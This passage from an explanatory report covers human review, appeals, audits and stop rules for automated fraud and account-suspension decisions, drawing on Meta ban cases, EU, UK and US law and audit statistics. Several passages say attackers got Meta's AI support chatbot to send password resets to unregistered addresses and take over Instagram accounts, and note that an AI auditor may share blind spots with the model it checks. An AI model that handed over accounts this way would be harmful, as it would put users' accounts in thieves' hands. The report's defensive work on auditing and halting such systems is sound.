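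Planted cases have to include both wrongly flagged customers and real frauds, or reviewers will learn that the right answer to a test is always to overturn the automated decision. They also have to look real, so old cases with confirmed outcomes work well if the company removes customers' personal details and makes sure that no test decision can affect a live account. But few cases have confirmed outcomes, and those may be easier than the ones nobody solved. Reviewers may also recognise the tests and concentrate only on them. When someone misses several, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a different task or retraining, treating the misses as a sign that the job has become too tiring, which may well be the cause.

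### When to remove a weak review

Some reviews will stay weak even after these changes. One argument for abolishing them is that a reviewer who approves nearly everything can give managers false assurance. Managers who believe someone is checking may let the software take more harmful actions or decide not to pay for another safeguard.

Suppose the company could instead offer wrongly flagged customers a quick identity check that clears 60% of them. The check alone would leave 40 of the 100 customers harmed, compared with 82 under the weak review. If the reviewer is the reason the company hasn't introduced the check, replacing her with it would help far more customers than keeping her. Using both would leave about 33 harmed. At $5 a review, keeping the reviewer alongside the check would cost about $70 for each of the seven extra customers helped, and more if the queue also contained real frauds.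 A company could reasonably decline to pay that to prevent a $50 inconvenience, but not to prevent a missed rent payment that leads to eviction.

A symbolic reviewer can also leave customers with fewer rights. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Uber judgments, Metikoš (2023) criticises the Amsterdam court for applying one right to an explanation only to fully automated decisions. Under that reading, a company that adds a human reviewer may no longer have to explain how its algorithm works, even if the algorithm was decisive. If the reviewer hardly looks at the case, the customer gets neither a proper review nor that explanation.

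The argument fails when nothing replaces the reviewer. Without her or the identity check, all 100 customers would be harmed instead of 82. The argument also doesn't justify automating account closures or fraud accusations, where a fixed rule can't settle the facts. For those decisions, the company should repair the review or stop taking the action until it has enough trained people. For a short hold or another easily reversed action, it can remove a review that keeps failing its planted tests, once the replacement is working. It should then stop telling customers that a person has checked their case.

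## Appeals and the legal right to a person

Even a careful reviewer can judge only the evidence in the file, and the customer has often had no chance to add to it. In an appeal, she can give her explanation and ask the company to decide the case again. If a bank stops a €900 payment made at three in the morning to an unfamiliar business abroad, the customer can explain that her flight was cancelled and the money is for a hotel room.

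Jane Ross-Davie, a nutrition coach in New Zealand, lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in February 2026. Meta eventually told her it was because of a picture of her toddler running around at the beach, according to FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026). She accepts that Meta might remove such a picture. But a reviewer who saw only the picture couldn't have known that the child was hers, which matters when the company is choosing between deleting one post and closing all her accounts.

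An appeal comes too late to stop a theft or save photographs the company has already deleted, so actions that are hard to undo still need a check beforehand.

### How an appeal fails

An appeal adds nothing if the same software checks the same evidence again. Lauren Anderson, a professor in Denver, received a warning that someone had logged into her Facebook account from New York while she slept. Meta disabled the account within hours and rejected her appeal almost at once. Denver7's *Meta promised more transparency after Oversight Board criticism* reports that her downloaded data showed unfamiliar network addresses and signs that someone had uploaded illegal images during an identity check. Software that rechecked only the images would probably produce the same result. The login records could have shown that the images came from someone else.

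The appeal form can have the same effect if it has no room for an explanation. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the Commission found that users did not appear able to give explanations or supporting evidence. Fran Ñurinda, a journalist in Berlin, told the German outlet netzpolitik.org that he followed Meta's appeal link and read that his documents were under review before he had submitted any. The outlet's *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (2026) says the Commission has not yet reached a final decision.

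Other customers can't reach the form because they must log in to the account they have lost. Some people opened a new account to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that offers contact with support staff, and Meta then closed the new account because banned users may not open another. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), from Meta's Oversight Board, summarises these reports from public comments, but the Board did not investigate each one. A company can fix this by sending a case number and an appeal link to every contact that was on file before the problem began, and accepting the appeal without a login. It should still verify who is appealing, because someone trying to steal the account could also file an appeal.

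A correct decision can also come too late to prevent harm. Ross-Davie waited nine months. Stan McDowall, a wedding photographer whose account Meta suspended in May 2026, couldn't pause his Facebook advertisements. By late October Meta had charged him $1,319.39 for them, and he estimated he had lost more than $6,000 in bookings. An appeal deadline should therefore depend on how quickly the customer loses money or contacts. While the appeal is pending, the company should stop any charges the customer can no longer control.

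Reaching an employee doesn't guarantee a proper appeal either. McDowall paid $72 for a subscription that let him speak to a person, but Meta blocked him after he had raised his case five times. Ann Austin, who runs an artists' platform in Hamburg, told netzpolitik.org that she paid for two subscriptions and spoke to one person, who couldn't help.

### The suspensions at Meta

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. More than 500 contacted the BBC. Meta had accused many of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and others of breaking its rules on cybersecurity or "account integrity", which covers harmful accounts. One man with advanced lung cancer lost his patient support groups for 12 days.

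The accusations continued into 2026. *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* (Knowles, 2026) described four people in the Chicago area who said Meta had wrongly accused them of endangering children. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees, but got the accounts back only when The New York Times intervened.

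Meta has conceded little. In June 2025 it acknowledged that a "technical error" had wrongly suspended some Facebook Groups but denied any wider problem, according to BBC's *Meta admits wrongly suspending Facebook Groups but denies wider problem*. In May 2026 it apologised for another technical issue that had cut off some Instagram users in Vietnam and said it had restored their accounts, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Meta apologizes after Instagram disruption affects users in Vietnam* (2026). It has also reversed individual bans after journalists asked about them. These reversals show that some bans were wrong, or at least that Meta wasn't prepared to defend them, and that its ordinary appeals had failed to correct them. They don't show how often Meta is wrong, because journalists tend to choose the most convincing cases.

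One of the BBC's cases suggests that human review alone is not enough to correct a wrongful ban. In May 2025, Meta banned a former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, for alleged child exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the case in June and agreed with the ban. In late July, Instagram restored his account and wrote that it had "got this wrong", but Meta banned him again hours after the BBC asked about him. Meta's systems seem not to have treated the reinstatement as final. A successful appeal should leave a record that stops the same evidence from triggering the same penalty again.

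In March 2026, Meta promised that people would keep "a key role" in appeals of account disablement. This could mean that an employee reads every such appeal, or that employees write the rules and examine a few difficult cases. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, describes the March plan differently, as giving AI more power over both bans and appeals. Months later, Meta laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done this work. When netzpolitik.org asked whether a person was guaranteed to oversee each appeal, Meta didn't answer. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Meta is keeping its promise.

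Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts defended the company's new moderation tools, saying that they make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the Times asked about. Even if both claims are true, an average improvement doesn't help someone the software has banned by mistake, and Meta hasn't published separate figures for permanent bans or appeals.

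### The Oversight Board's first account ban

On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, published its first decision on a permanent account ban, which it upheld. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta had reviewed those posts only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. People who report a threat can therefore find it as hard to reach a reviewer as people whom Meta has banned, and a company that moved all its reviewers to appeals would make it harder for people reporting threats.

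More than 750 people sent eligible comments, many of them about false accusations of child exploitation. Under its current rules, the Board can't hear their appeals because only Meta can refer an account ban to it. But it concluded that an appeal isn't effective if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process". It asked platforms to let users give written reasons and to prioritize human review in borderline cases. The Board thought this especially important where one violation is enough for a permanent ban, since a single mistake by the software can then get a user permanently banned.

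The Board also suggested penalties between a warning and a ban. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its content rules. It only stops them from broadcasting live, which many users never do. Putting an account into read-only mode would stop harmful posts during an appeal while letting the owner keep access to their messages and photographs. The Board made no formal recommendations in its decision and only offered principles to the industry, though some press reports call its conclusions recommendations.

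### What overturn rates can measure

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), users can take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays most of the cost. These bodies publish how often they disagree with platforms, and those figures are the closest thing to an outside check on the platforms' decisions.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. Its data can support three very different rates:

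| What counts | Decisions | In the user's favour |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 10,285 | 88% |
| Decisions after a review of the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Account suspensions after a review | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 88% is nearly useless as a measure of accuracy, because in 7,378 cases the platform didn't supply the content and the centre found for the user by default. The 59% also includes people who wanted a platform to remove someone else's post, and the centre sided with them 63% of the time. For a company worried about wrongful bans, the relevant figure is 35%, but it comes from a tiny part of more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes. According to The Public's *Facebook leaves no room for appeal*, Meta supplied evidence in fewer than 100 of 4,600 disputes. If Meta found it easier to supply evidence for its better-justified bans, the true rate among these disputes is higher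 than 35%.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that another body, User Rights in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of those where it could examine the substance. Two of the five writers work for User Rights and the other three for a company that sells moderation software, so all of them benefit if platforms take such bodies seriously. The two bodies handle different mixes of disputes, which may explain much of the gap between 59% and 72%.

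As in Michigan, the people who appeal are not a random sample, so none of these rates shows what share of all suspensions are wrong. Suppose a service suspends 10,000 accounts and 500 of the suspensions are mistakes, an error rate of 5%. If 60% of the wrongly suspended owners appeal and 10% of the rightly suspended owners do, the service receives 300 justified appeals and 950 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would overturn 24% of the suspensions appealed, almost five times the true error rate.

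The bias can also go the other way. If the appeal form requires a login and only 5% of the wrongly suspended owners can submit it, 25 of the 975 appeals are justified. The overturn rate falls to 2.6%, even though the service has made the same number of mistakes. A manager who rewarded a low overturn rate would therefore reward the service for blocking justified appeals.

The European bodies exclude some of the people with the most serious complaints. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't handle disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it would have excluded Rodney's case on both grounds. The Hungarian body rejected disputes over accounts suspended after a hack because it could not identify a distinct decision to challenge.

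Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee a remedy, since platforms need only consider the decision in good faith. According to RTÉ, Meta had carried out around 100 of Appeals Centre Europe's overturn decisions up to August 2025, about half of those in cases where it replied. Eder and colleagues report that, across all dispute outcomes, people who took disputes to User Rights got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and under 7% at Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide.

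### A checklist for the EU and the UK

Whether the law requires companies to involve a person depends on the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart cover serious automated decisions of almost any kind, and narrower laws add duties for particular types of decision.

| Decision | Law and people covered | What triggers the right | What the person must be able to do | Exception for security or fraud |
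|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any serious decision, EU | GDPR Article 22: anyone whose data the GDPR protects | Software alone makes a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Intervene, hear the customer's view and let her contest the result | EU or national law may authorise automated decisions, including for fraud monitoring, if it adds safeguards |
| Any serious decision, UK | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025: anyone the UK GDPR protects | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Hear her representations, intervene and let her contest the result | No general exception in the new articles |
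| Suspending a user's account, EU | DSA Article 20(6): users of online platforms, except most small ones | The user complains within six months | Supervise the outcome, with suitable qualifications; software alone can't decide | None for fraud, but a platform may pause complaints from someone who often files baseless ones |
| Restricting, suspending or closing a platform worker's account, EU | Platform Work Directive: drivers, couriers and others who work through a platform | The decision itself | Make the decision; on request, review it and reply within two weeks | None stated |
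| Selling a financial service at a distance, EU | Directive 2023/2673: consumers | The seller uses online tools such as a chatbot | Explain the contract before signing, and afterwards in justified cases | None stated, but laws on specific products can take precedence |
| Blocking a card, EU | Second Payment Services Directive, Article 68: payment customers | The bank suspects fraud or a security problem | No person required; the bank must give reasons and unblock the card once they no longer apply | The bank may withhold reasons if giving them would compromise security |
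| Credit scoring and public benefits, EU | AI Act: people whom a high-risk system affects | An organisation uses AI for a listed purpose | Understand the output, and disregard or override it | The credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud |

Article 22 of the GDPR allows fully automated decisions if a contract makes them necessary, the customer explicitly consents, or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the company must offer the customer human review afterwards. The regulation's explanatory recitals mention fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise, but a company can't claim that exception merely because its policy calls the software a security tool. A five-minute hold on a card payment probably isn't significant enough to trigger the article, but a freeze that stops someone from paying rent could be.

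Article 22 applies only where a decision rests "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by splitting the work. In the SCHUFA case, a German credit agency calculated a score and a lender refused a woman a loan. This split allowed the agency to deny making a decision and the lender to deny calculating anything. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose fraud score almost always determines whether a bank opens an account. Adding an employee who merely confirms the result may not take a company outside the article, as the Uber judgments described earlier showed.

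In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text would make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Customers could still ask for human intervention. The current text stays in force unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopt the change.

In the UK, the 2025 Act has already replaced Article 22 with a general permission for automated decisions, subject to safeguards, but it kept tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. It defines a decision as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved, so approving cases without reading them shouldn't count as meaningful involvement.

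Article 20(6) of the DSA is the rule that applies most directly to appeals at Meta. It requires qualified staff to supervise the outcome, which is weaker than requiring a person to decide each case. A platform might argue that an employee who oversees thousands of automated answers is enough. Article 20 also requires the complaint system to be easy to access and to allow substantiated complaints, so a form with no room for an explanation is hard to defend. The article may not cover someone who has forgotten her password and fails a recovery check, since the platform hasn't penalised her for breaking a rule. She may have to rely on the GDPR.

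Unlike the others, the Platform Work Directive requires a person to make the original decision. Software may flag a courier's account, but a person must suspend it. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. If the decision was wrong, the platform must correct it or offer compensation. National governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law, so a platform needs to check the text in each country.

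The EU's planned payment services regulation goes further than its current payment rules. Under a political agreement that Parliament and the Council reached in November 2025, payment firms will have to monitor transactions for fraud and give customers access to human support as well as chatbots. The regulation doesn't apply yet and has a long transition period. Access to an employee is also weaker than a right to have that person reconsider a frozen account.

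Under the AI Act, whether fraud detection counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. The entry for credit scoring excludes a bank's fraud detector, but the entry for public benefits has no such exclusion, so software like Michigan's MiDAS would probably be high-risk if a European agency used it to withdraw or reclaim payments. The act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it and be made aware of automation bias. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment that month had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

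### A checklist for the United States

No federal law gives Americans a general right to have a person review an automated decision. The rules mostly require a company to send a notice or investigate, and it can often do so with software.

| Decision | Law and people covered | What triggers the right | What the company or agency must do | Exception for security or fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a theft report | Electronic Fund Transfer Act: consumers with bank accounts | The customer reports an error | Investigate, explain its findings in writing and supply the documents on request; no person required | Suspicion doesn't excuse the bank from investigating |
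| Refusing or ending credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act: applicants and borrowers | The lender refuses, or worsens the terms | Give specific reasons, or tell her how to get them; no person required | Usually doesn't cover a single declined purchase |
| Refusing an account over a screening report | Fair Credit Reporting Act: consumers | The bank relies on another company's report | Name that company, which must recheck disputed facts, usually within 30 days | The reporting company may drop frivolous disputes |
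| Denying unemployment benefits | Social Security Act: claimants | The state denies the claim | Offer a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal | None for suspected fraud |
| Refusing a loan, bank account or job, California | State privacy regulations, from 1 January 2027: residents who deal with larger businesses | Software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | Let her opt out, or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the result | The business may withhold details that would help fraudsters |
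| Serious decisions based on profiling, Virginia | Consumer Data Protection Act: residents | Software profiles her for the decision | Let her opt out; no person required | The act doesn't restrict fraud prevention |

The Bank of America order described earlier is stricter than the first row of the table, but it binds only that bank and covers only its unemployment cards. People who claim benefits have the strongest right in the table, because a government agency has to give them a hearing. Someone banned from a social network has no equivalent right, and federal law shields platforms from many lawsuits over what they remove.

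California's regulations come closest to a right to a person, because a business can avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a qualified employee. The employee must know how to interpret the software's output and have the authority to change the decision. But the rules don't cover ordinary social media bans. California's privacy act also exempts most of the customer data that banks hold under federal financial privacy law, and Virginia exempts banks altogether.

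Colorado's 2024 AI act went further and provided for an appeal with human review where technically feasible. It exempted most anti-fraud software that didn't use facial recognition. The state postponed the act to June 2026, and lawmakers have since worked on a replacement, so a company with customers there should check the current text.

### Whether these rights help fraudsters

Security teams object that a right to human review slows them down and gives criminals another way to gain access, since criminals can appeal too. Written reasons may teach them what to avoid next time, and they can send so many appeals that honest customers wait for months.

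The first part of this objection is weak for most of the laws in the tables. They provide for a person to step in after the decision, so software can still stop a payment or suspend an account within a second. The Platform Work Directive is the exception. If a thief takes over a courier's account at two in the morning, the platform needs someone awake to suspend it. Ending the thief's session or delaying one payout might not count as restricting the account, but the directive also covers decisions that cause equivalent harm, and no court has settled which ones do. A platform that operates at night should budget for an employee on call.

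The cost of appeals from criminals is a more serious problem. In the earlier example, the service received 1,250 appeals against 10,000 suspensions. Suppose each appeal takes 15 minutes to review and costs $12.50, the reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, and every fraudster they reinstate costs $500. They restore 270 honest customers and 95 fraudsters, at a total cost of $63,125. The appeals are therefore worth their cost if a wrongful suspension harms each honest customer by more than about $234. McDowall lost many times that amount.

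If fraudsters had nothing to lose by appealing and all 9,500 did, the service would need more than 16 reviewers instead of about two. It would reinstate 950 fraudsters, and the break-even harm would rise to about $2,200. For low-value accounts, an unrestricted right to a person could then cost more than it saves.

The service can reduce these numbers without refusing anyone a hearing. If an identity check before the appeal stopped four out of five fraudsters and no honest customers, the break-even harm would fall to about $450. In practice, some honest customers would fail the check, so they need another way to prove who they are. The service can also accept only one appeal per decision unless the customer has new evidence, and limit a restored account's permissions for a few days. Software can sort the appeals by urgency, as long as it doesn't reject any.

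Written reasons can leave out the exact rule or score, just as the notice of a hold can. Suppose a bank tells a customer that it froze her account because someone changed her phone number and then tried to send $3,000 to a new payee. She can respond, while a thief who reads the same explanation learns only about his own actions.

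## Auditing an automated workflow and stopping it

Appeals show a company only the errors that customers notice and manage to report. When employees don't review each case, the company has to look for the other errors itself, and it needs a way to stop the software when it finds them.

### How long a random sample takes

Suppose an analyst re-examines 100 randomly chosen decisions every day. If p is the share of all decisions that are wrong, the chance that her audit sample contains at least one error is:

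1 − (1 − p)^100

If 1% of decisions are wrong, she has a 63% chance of finding an error each day, so she will probably find one on the first or second day. If 0.1% are wrong, her daily chance is under 10%, and she will need about ten days on average. By then, a service that makes 100,000 decisions a day would have made about 1,000 wrong ones.

A run of clean audits is also weaker evidence than managers may expect. By the rule of three, a company that audits n random decisions and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it needs 3,000 clean audits, which would take this analyst a month. If the true rate were 0.1%, 3,000 audits would still find no errors about 5% of the time. If she finds one error, the same claim requires about 4,700 audits. The claim also describes the month as a whole, and only her last 100 audits could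 have caught a fault that appeared yesterday.

### Auditing the riskiest actions

The analyst can find some faults much sooner by choosing where to look. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 daily decisions give a thief control of an account, and all 100 are among 2,000 password resets sent to a newly supplied address, so 5% of those resets are wrong. If she uses her 100 audits on that group, she has a 99% chance of finding a theft on the first day. Even 20 audits would give her a 64% chance.

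A targeted sample finds only the kinds of error the company thought to look for. Each day, the analyst could take 80 audits from the risky resets and 20 from everything else, but with only 20, it would take about 50 days on average to find a fault that affects one decision in a thousand.

Meta hasn't published how many resets its tool handled during the 44 days of the Instagram breach, so outsiders can't calculate how quickly audits would have exposed the flaw. If the average of 460 thefts a day made up 0.1% of all resets, 100 random audits a day would have had about a 1% chance of missing every theft over the 44 days. If they made up 0.01%, that chance would have been 64%.

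An audit of resets to unregistered addresses could have exposed the flaw on the first day anyone exploited it, because the system should have rejected every such request. Where a fixed rule defines the error, a company can check every case instead of a sample. A separate program can compare the destination of each reset link with the address on file before the request and report any mismatch. It should read the destination from the mail system's records, because the recovery tool may have recorded a wrong address as verified.

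### Errors that the auditor doesn't recognise

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half, the average wait at a 0.1% error rate doubles to about 20 days, and 3,000 audits that find no errors support only the claim that the error rate is below 0.2%. If her screen shows a thief's address as verified, she may recognise none of the thefts, however many cases she reads.

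Planted test cases measure how many errors an auditor catches, but they can overstate how well she catches the software's own errors. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses the software's own errors with how often the same checker misses errors from another source. If an auditor misses 10% of planted errors but 40% of the software's own, the ratio is 4, which suggests that she and the software share a blind spot. To measure the rate for the software's own errors, the company needs some that were discovered independently of the auditor, for example through victims' reports.

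A second AI model could audit every decision cheaply, but it may share even more blind spots with the first. Ghanem cites research finding that different language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Buying the auditing model from another company doesn't guarantee independence, since both companies may have trained on much of the same data. The ratio should be measured for each type of error, and again whenever either model changes.

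### When the evidence permits automation

A fraud model can assign a score with high confidence without giving a company good reason to act on it. The score ranks cases by risk using past patterns. It doesn't show how many of today's safest-looking payments are fraudulent, and as described earlier, Deng proved that no amount of old data can show this without an assumption about how fast fraud changes. Deng therefore treats permission to automate as a separate decision, which the company renews each period using audits.

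The company first chooses the highest error rate it will accept for each action, such as 2% fraud among payments that software approves. It audits a fixed share of all cases at random, whatever their scores. For each possible cutoff, it takes the audits whose true outcomes have arrived and calculates the highest error rate that they leave plausible. It then adds an allowance for how much the risk may have risen since those cases occurred. The software may act alone on that side of the cutoff only if:

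plausible error rate + (allowance per day × average age of the audits) ≤ accepted error rate

Every other case goes to a person.

Deng gives an example from simulated audits of real online payments. On the first test day, outcomes were known for 6,643 audited low-scoring payments, 85 of which were fraudulent. The highest plausible error rate was 1.906%, just below the 2% limit. With no allowance for rising risk, the software could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts had to judge the other 490 and audit 308 of the approved ones. The evidence didn't support blocking any payment automatically.

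A small allowance for the age of the audits would have reversed that permission. The audits were 15 days old on average, so adding 0.01 percentage points per day would have raised the total by 0.15 points and put it over the limit. The company would then have had to choose a stricter cutoff.

Late outcomes weaken the evidence because fewer audits are ready to use and those that are ready are older. Pooling audits over a longer period gives a larger sample but raises its average age. Suppose the accepted error rate is 0.1%. If the allowance for age takes up half of that rate, the company needs about 6,000 clean audits instead of 3,000. If the allowance takes up the full 0.1%, no number of audits is enough. The company also needs more evidence if it tests several cutoffs at once, since one may look safe by chance. With forty cutoffs and no allowance for age, it would need about 6,700 clean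 audits for each cutoff to keep the overall risk of a mistaken claim at 5%.

In the European card data, with a 10% audit rate, the evidence supported automation about 25% of the time when outcomes were known immediately, but only 3% of the time when they arrived seven hours late. Real customers may take weeks to report fraud.

### What the audits cost and what the experiments found

Audits also take up analysts' time, which automation was supposed to free. In the online payment data, with outcomes arriving three days late, auditing 5% of cases left people to handle 27% of all payments, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% reduced their share to 23%. Auditing 30% raised it to 38%, since the extra checks took more work than the extra automation saved.

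Deng's main experiments used three sets of real transactions but simulated the audits and the delays. Each period lasted a day for online payments, an hour for card payments and a longer time step for Bitcoin.

| Data | Fraud accepted among automatic approvals | Share audited | Automated, with no allowance for rising risk | Cases people handled, including audits | Automated, if risk may rise each period by 2.5% of the limit |
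|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 2% | 10% | 84% | 24% | 5% |
| European card payments | 0.1% | 20% | 67% | 46% | 5% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 2% | 30% | 81% | 43% | 60% |

The table counts some cases twice because software decided them and a person then audited them. In the Bitcoin data, auditing was more than half of the work people did. The rows have different limits and periods, so they don't show which type of fraud is easiest to automate.

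The last column shows how much the result depends on the company's allowance for rising risk, which it has to choose before it sees the audit results. Deng tried to estimate this allowance from earlier data but had too few audits. In a separate test where the true risk was slightly above the limit, a company that made no allowance could wrongly permit automation almost every time. With half the correct allowance, it did so up to 61% of the time, and with the correct allowance, about 4% of the time. Too large an allowance is safer but can rule out nearly all automation, including safe automation.

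No single allowance works as a warning level for every company. In a fourth test, on synthetic bank account applications, allowing the risk to rise by 10% of the limit each month left 99% of decisions automated. Deng had predicted that this allowance would stop all automation.

Deng's method also didn't clearly outperform simpler ones. A cutoff fixed once at the start automated more of the card and Bitcoin decisions than Deng's method did. In the Bitcoin data, errors exceeded the limit in about 20% of the results under Deng's method and 21% under the fixed cutoff. These results don't contradict Deng's guarantee, which covers the underlying risk rather than the errors in each batch, but they show that a company using the method may still exceed its error limit in some weeks.

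A company can also stay within a limit on the number of errors and still lose a lot of money. Among card payments that the software approved, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the transactions. A company that worries about large losses needs a separate limit on the value of the errors. Deng didn't test the method with working analysts, whose audits would sometimes be wrong.

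### Signals between audits

Other signals can reveal a fault before the audits do. Each should go to a named employee with the authority to act on it.

| Signal | Fault it can reveal | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about one action | The software is repeating a mistake | Customers who are locked out can't reach the form |
| Reversals on appeal | A rule or model is penalising honest customers | Few of those customers manage to appeal |
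| A burst of one action | An attacker has found a weakness, or the software is acting on a faulty file | The attacker works slowly |
| Owners who reply "this wasn't me" to a notice | The identity check is letting impostors through | The notice goes to the thief, or the owner ignores it |
| Reports from researchers, journalists or the police | Outsiders know of a weakness that the company has missed | The report is false, or arrives after the damage |

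A company should track most of these as rates, because 50 disputed notices out of 1,000 are far more alarming than 50 out of 100,000. It should also investigate a sudden fall, since complaints may have stopped because the complaint form is broken.

Some users take their complaints outside the company. *Attorney General Hilgers Joins Bipartisan Coalition Calling on Meta*, a statement from the Nebraska Attorney General, reported that users who struggled to get help from Meta with hijacked Facebook and Instagram accounts had turned to their attorneys general. A company that counts only the complaints in its own system would miss these, so it should also ask regulators and consumer groups what they are hearing.

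The Instagram attackers used a VPN, a service that hides a user's real location, to appear to be near the account's owner. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) also describes attackers advertising stolen usernames on Telegram. A location check on one request might have found nothing unusual, but a count of how many accounts had sent links to the same mailbox or received requests from the same VPN could have looked odd, as could a sudden supply of short usernames for sale. Researchers publicised the method over a weekend, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), so someone has to monitor outside reports on weekends too.

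### A rule for stopping

The company should decide in advance what will stop the software. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 0.1% and audits 100 random decisions a day. If one confirmed error stopped the software, bad luck alone would stop it about every ten days. If the rule required two errors in a day, bad luck would stop it about once every seven months, while a fault that made 2% of decisions wrong would have a 60% chance of stopping it on the first day. But a single error should be enough if it shows that a fixed rule has failed, as when a reset link goes to an unregistered address.

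Anyone on duty in support, fraud or security should be able to stop an action without asking a manager. Suppose stopping resets to new addresses for a day costs $10,000 in delays and extra work, and a real fault would let thieves take 100 accounts at $500 each, for a total loss of $50,000. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 20%, so employees shouldn't wait for proof, and nobody should punish them for a false alarm.

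A separate program should also stop the action automatically when a count passes its limit. Ghanem argues that the power to stop a system has to come from outside it, because an attacker who has compromised the system may also have compromised its internal checks. Attackers could also trigger stops to inconvenience customers, so the program should stop the affected action, such as resets to new addresses, and leave the rest of the service running.

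The effect of stopping an automated workflow depends on what it does. If account recovery software stops, accounts stay as they are. If fraud software stops, every payment might go through, including fraudulent ones. The company could instead fall back on a few fixed rules, such as a short hold on large payments to new recipients. When software that freezes accounts goes wrong, a person should approve any new freeze, and reviewers should start with the accounts it froze most recently.

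Customers still need service while the automated workflow is stopped. Those who have a saved recovery code or can open the mailbox on file should be able to use either to recover their accounts as usual. The others should get a case number, a realistic estimate of the wait and a place in a queue that a person handles. The company should stop its AI support assistant from offering resets it can no longer provide.

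Ghanem also recommends drills that measure how long a stop takes. At Instagram's average of 460 thefts a day, about 19 people would have lost their accounts during each hour of delay. After each drill, testers should try the action through the app, the website and direct requests to the company's servers. Testers who checked only the app would miss a repair that hid the tool without disabling it. Android Authority relayed an unconfirmed claim that Meta had made this kind of repair.

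### Finding and undoing past decisions

The company can undo wrong decisions only if it can find them. For each decision, it should record the request, the evidence, the version of the rule or model, the action taken and the account's contact details before that action. When it discovers a fault, it should search all the decisions made since the faulty version went live, even if the first known victim came later.

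The company should cut off intruders before it settles who owns each account. Meta did this by requiring anyone using a potentially affected account to authenticate. That was better than reversing every reset, because the real owners may have made some of them.

The company should next restore what the intruder changed, including contact details, usernames and connections to other accounts. It should write to the owner at addresses recorded before the faulty period, since a thief may have added newer ones, and it shouldn't wait for a complete list of affected accounts. Meta began sending warnings within days, but the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give 19 June as the date of the formal notice, 19 days after the discovery.

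A bank that wrongly freezes a customer's account should restore her access, refund any fees the freeze caused and withdraw any fraud report it sent to other companies, without waiting for her to ask. Some harm can't be undone, such as a stranger having read her messages, and the company should tell her about that too.

### Conditions for a restart

Restarting the workflow should be harder than stopping it. The person accountable for it and someone who didn't build the software should both approve the restart. They need to see what caused the fault, and a test showing that the requests that wrongly succeeded before now fail through every route. That test covers only the known fault, so they should also see the results of attempts to get past the repaired workflow by people who haven't been told how the repair works.

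When users said that Instagram takeovers continued after the announced fix, Meta could have answered them more convincingly by publishing the results of an independent test.

The software should restart with a low cap, and people should audit every risky decision at first. If it makes 300 risky decisions a day, 3,000 clean audits take ten days. The stop rule should stay in force during this period, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

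### Removing review in stages

A company automating a workflow for the first time can take much the same steps. Suppose its reviewers judge 1,000 cases a day and spend six minutes on each.

| Stage | Software decides | People decide | Automated decisions audited | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Small share | 50 | 950 | 50 | 100 |
| Half | 500 | 500 | 100 | 60 |
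| Most cases | 900 | 100 | 90 | 19 |

In the parallel run, the software records what it would have done, but people make every decision without seeing its answer. A third person looks into disagreements, because either side may be wrong. That person should also check some cases where the software and the reviewer agreed, since they may have made the same mistake. This stage saves no labour, but the software can't harm anyone while the company learns where it fails.

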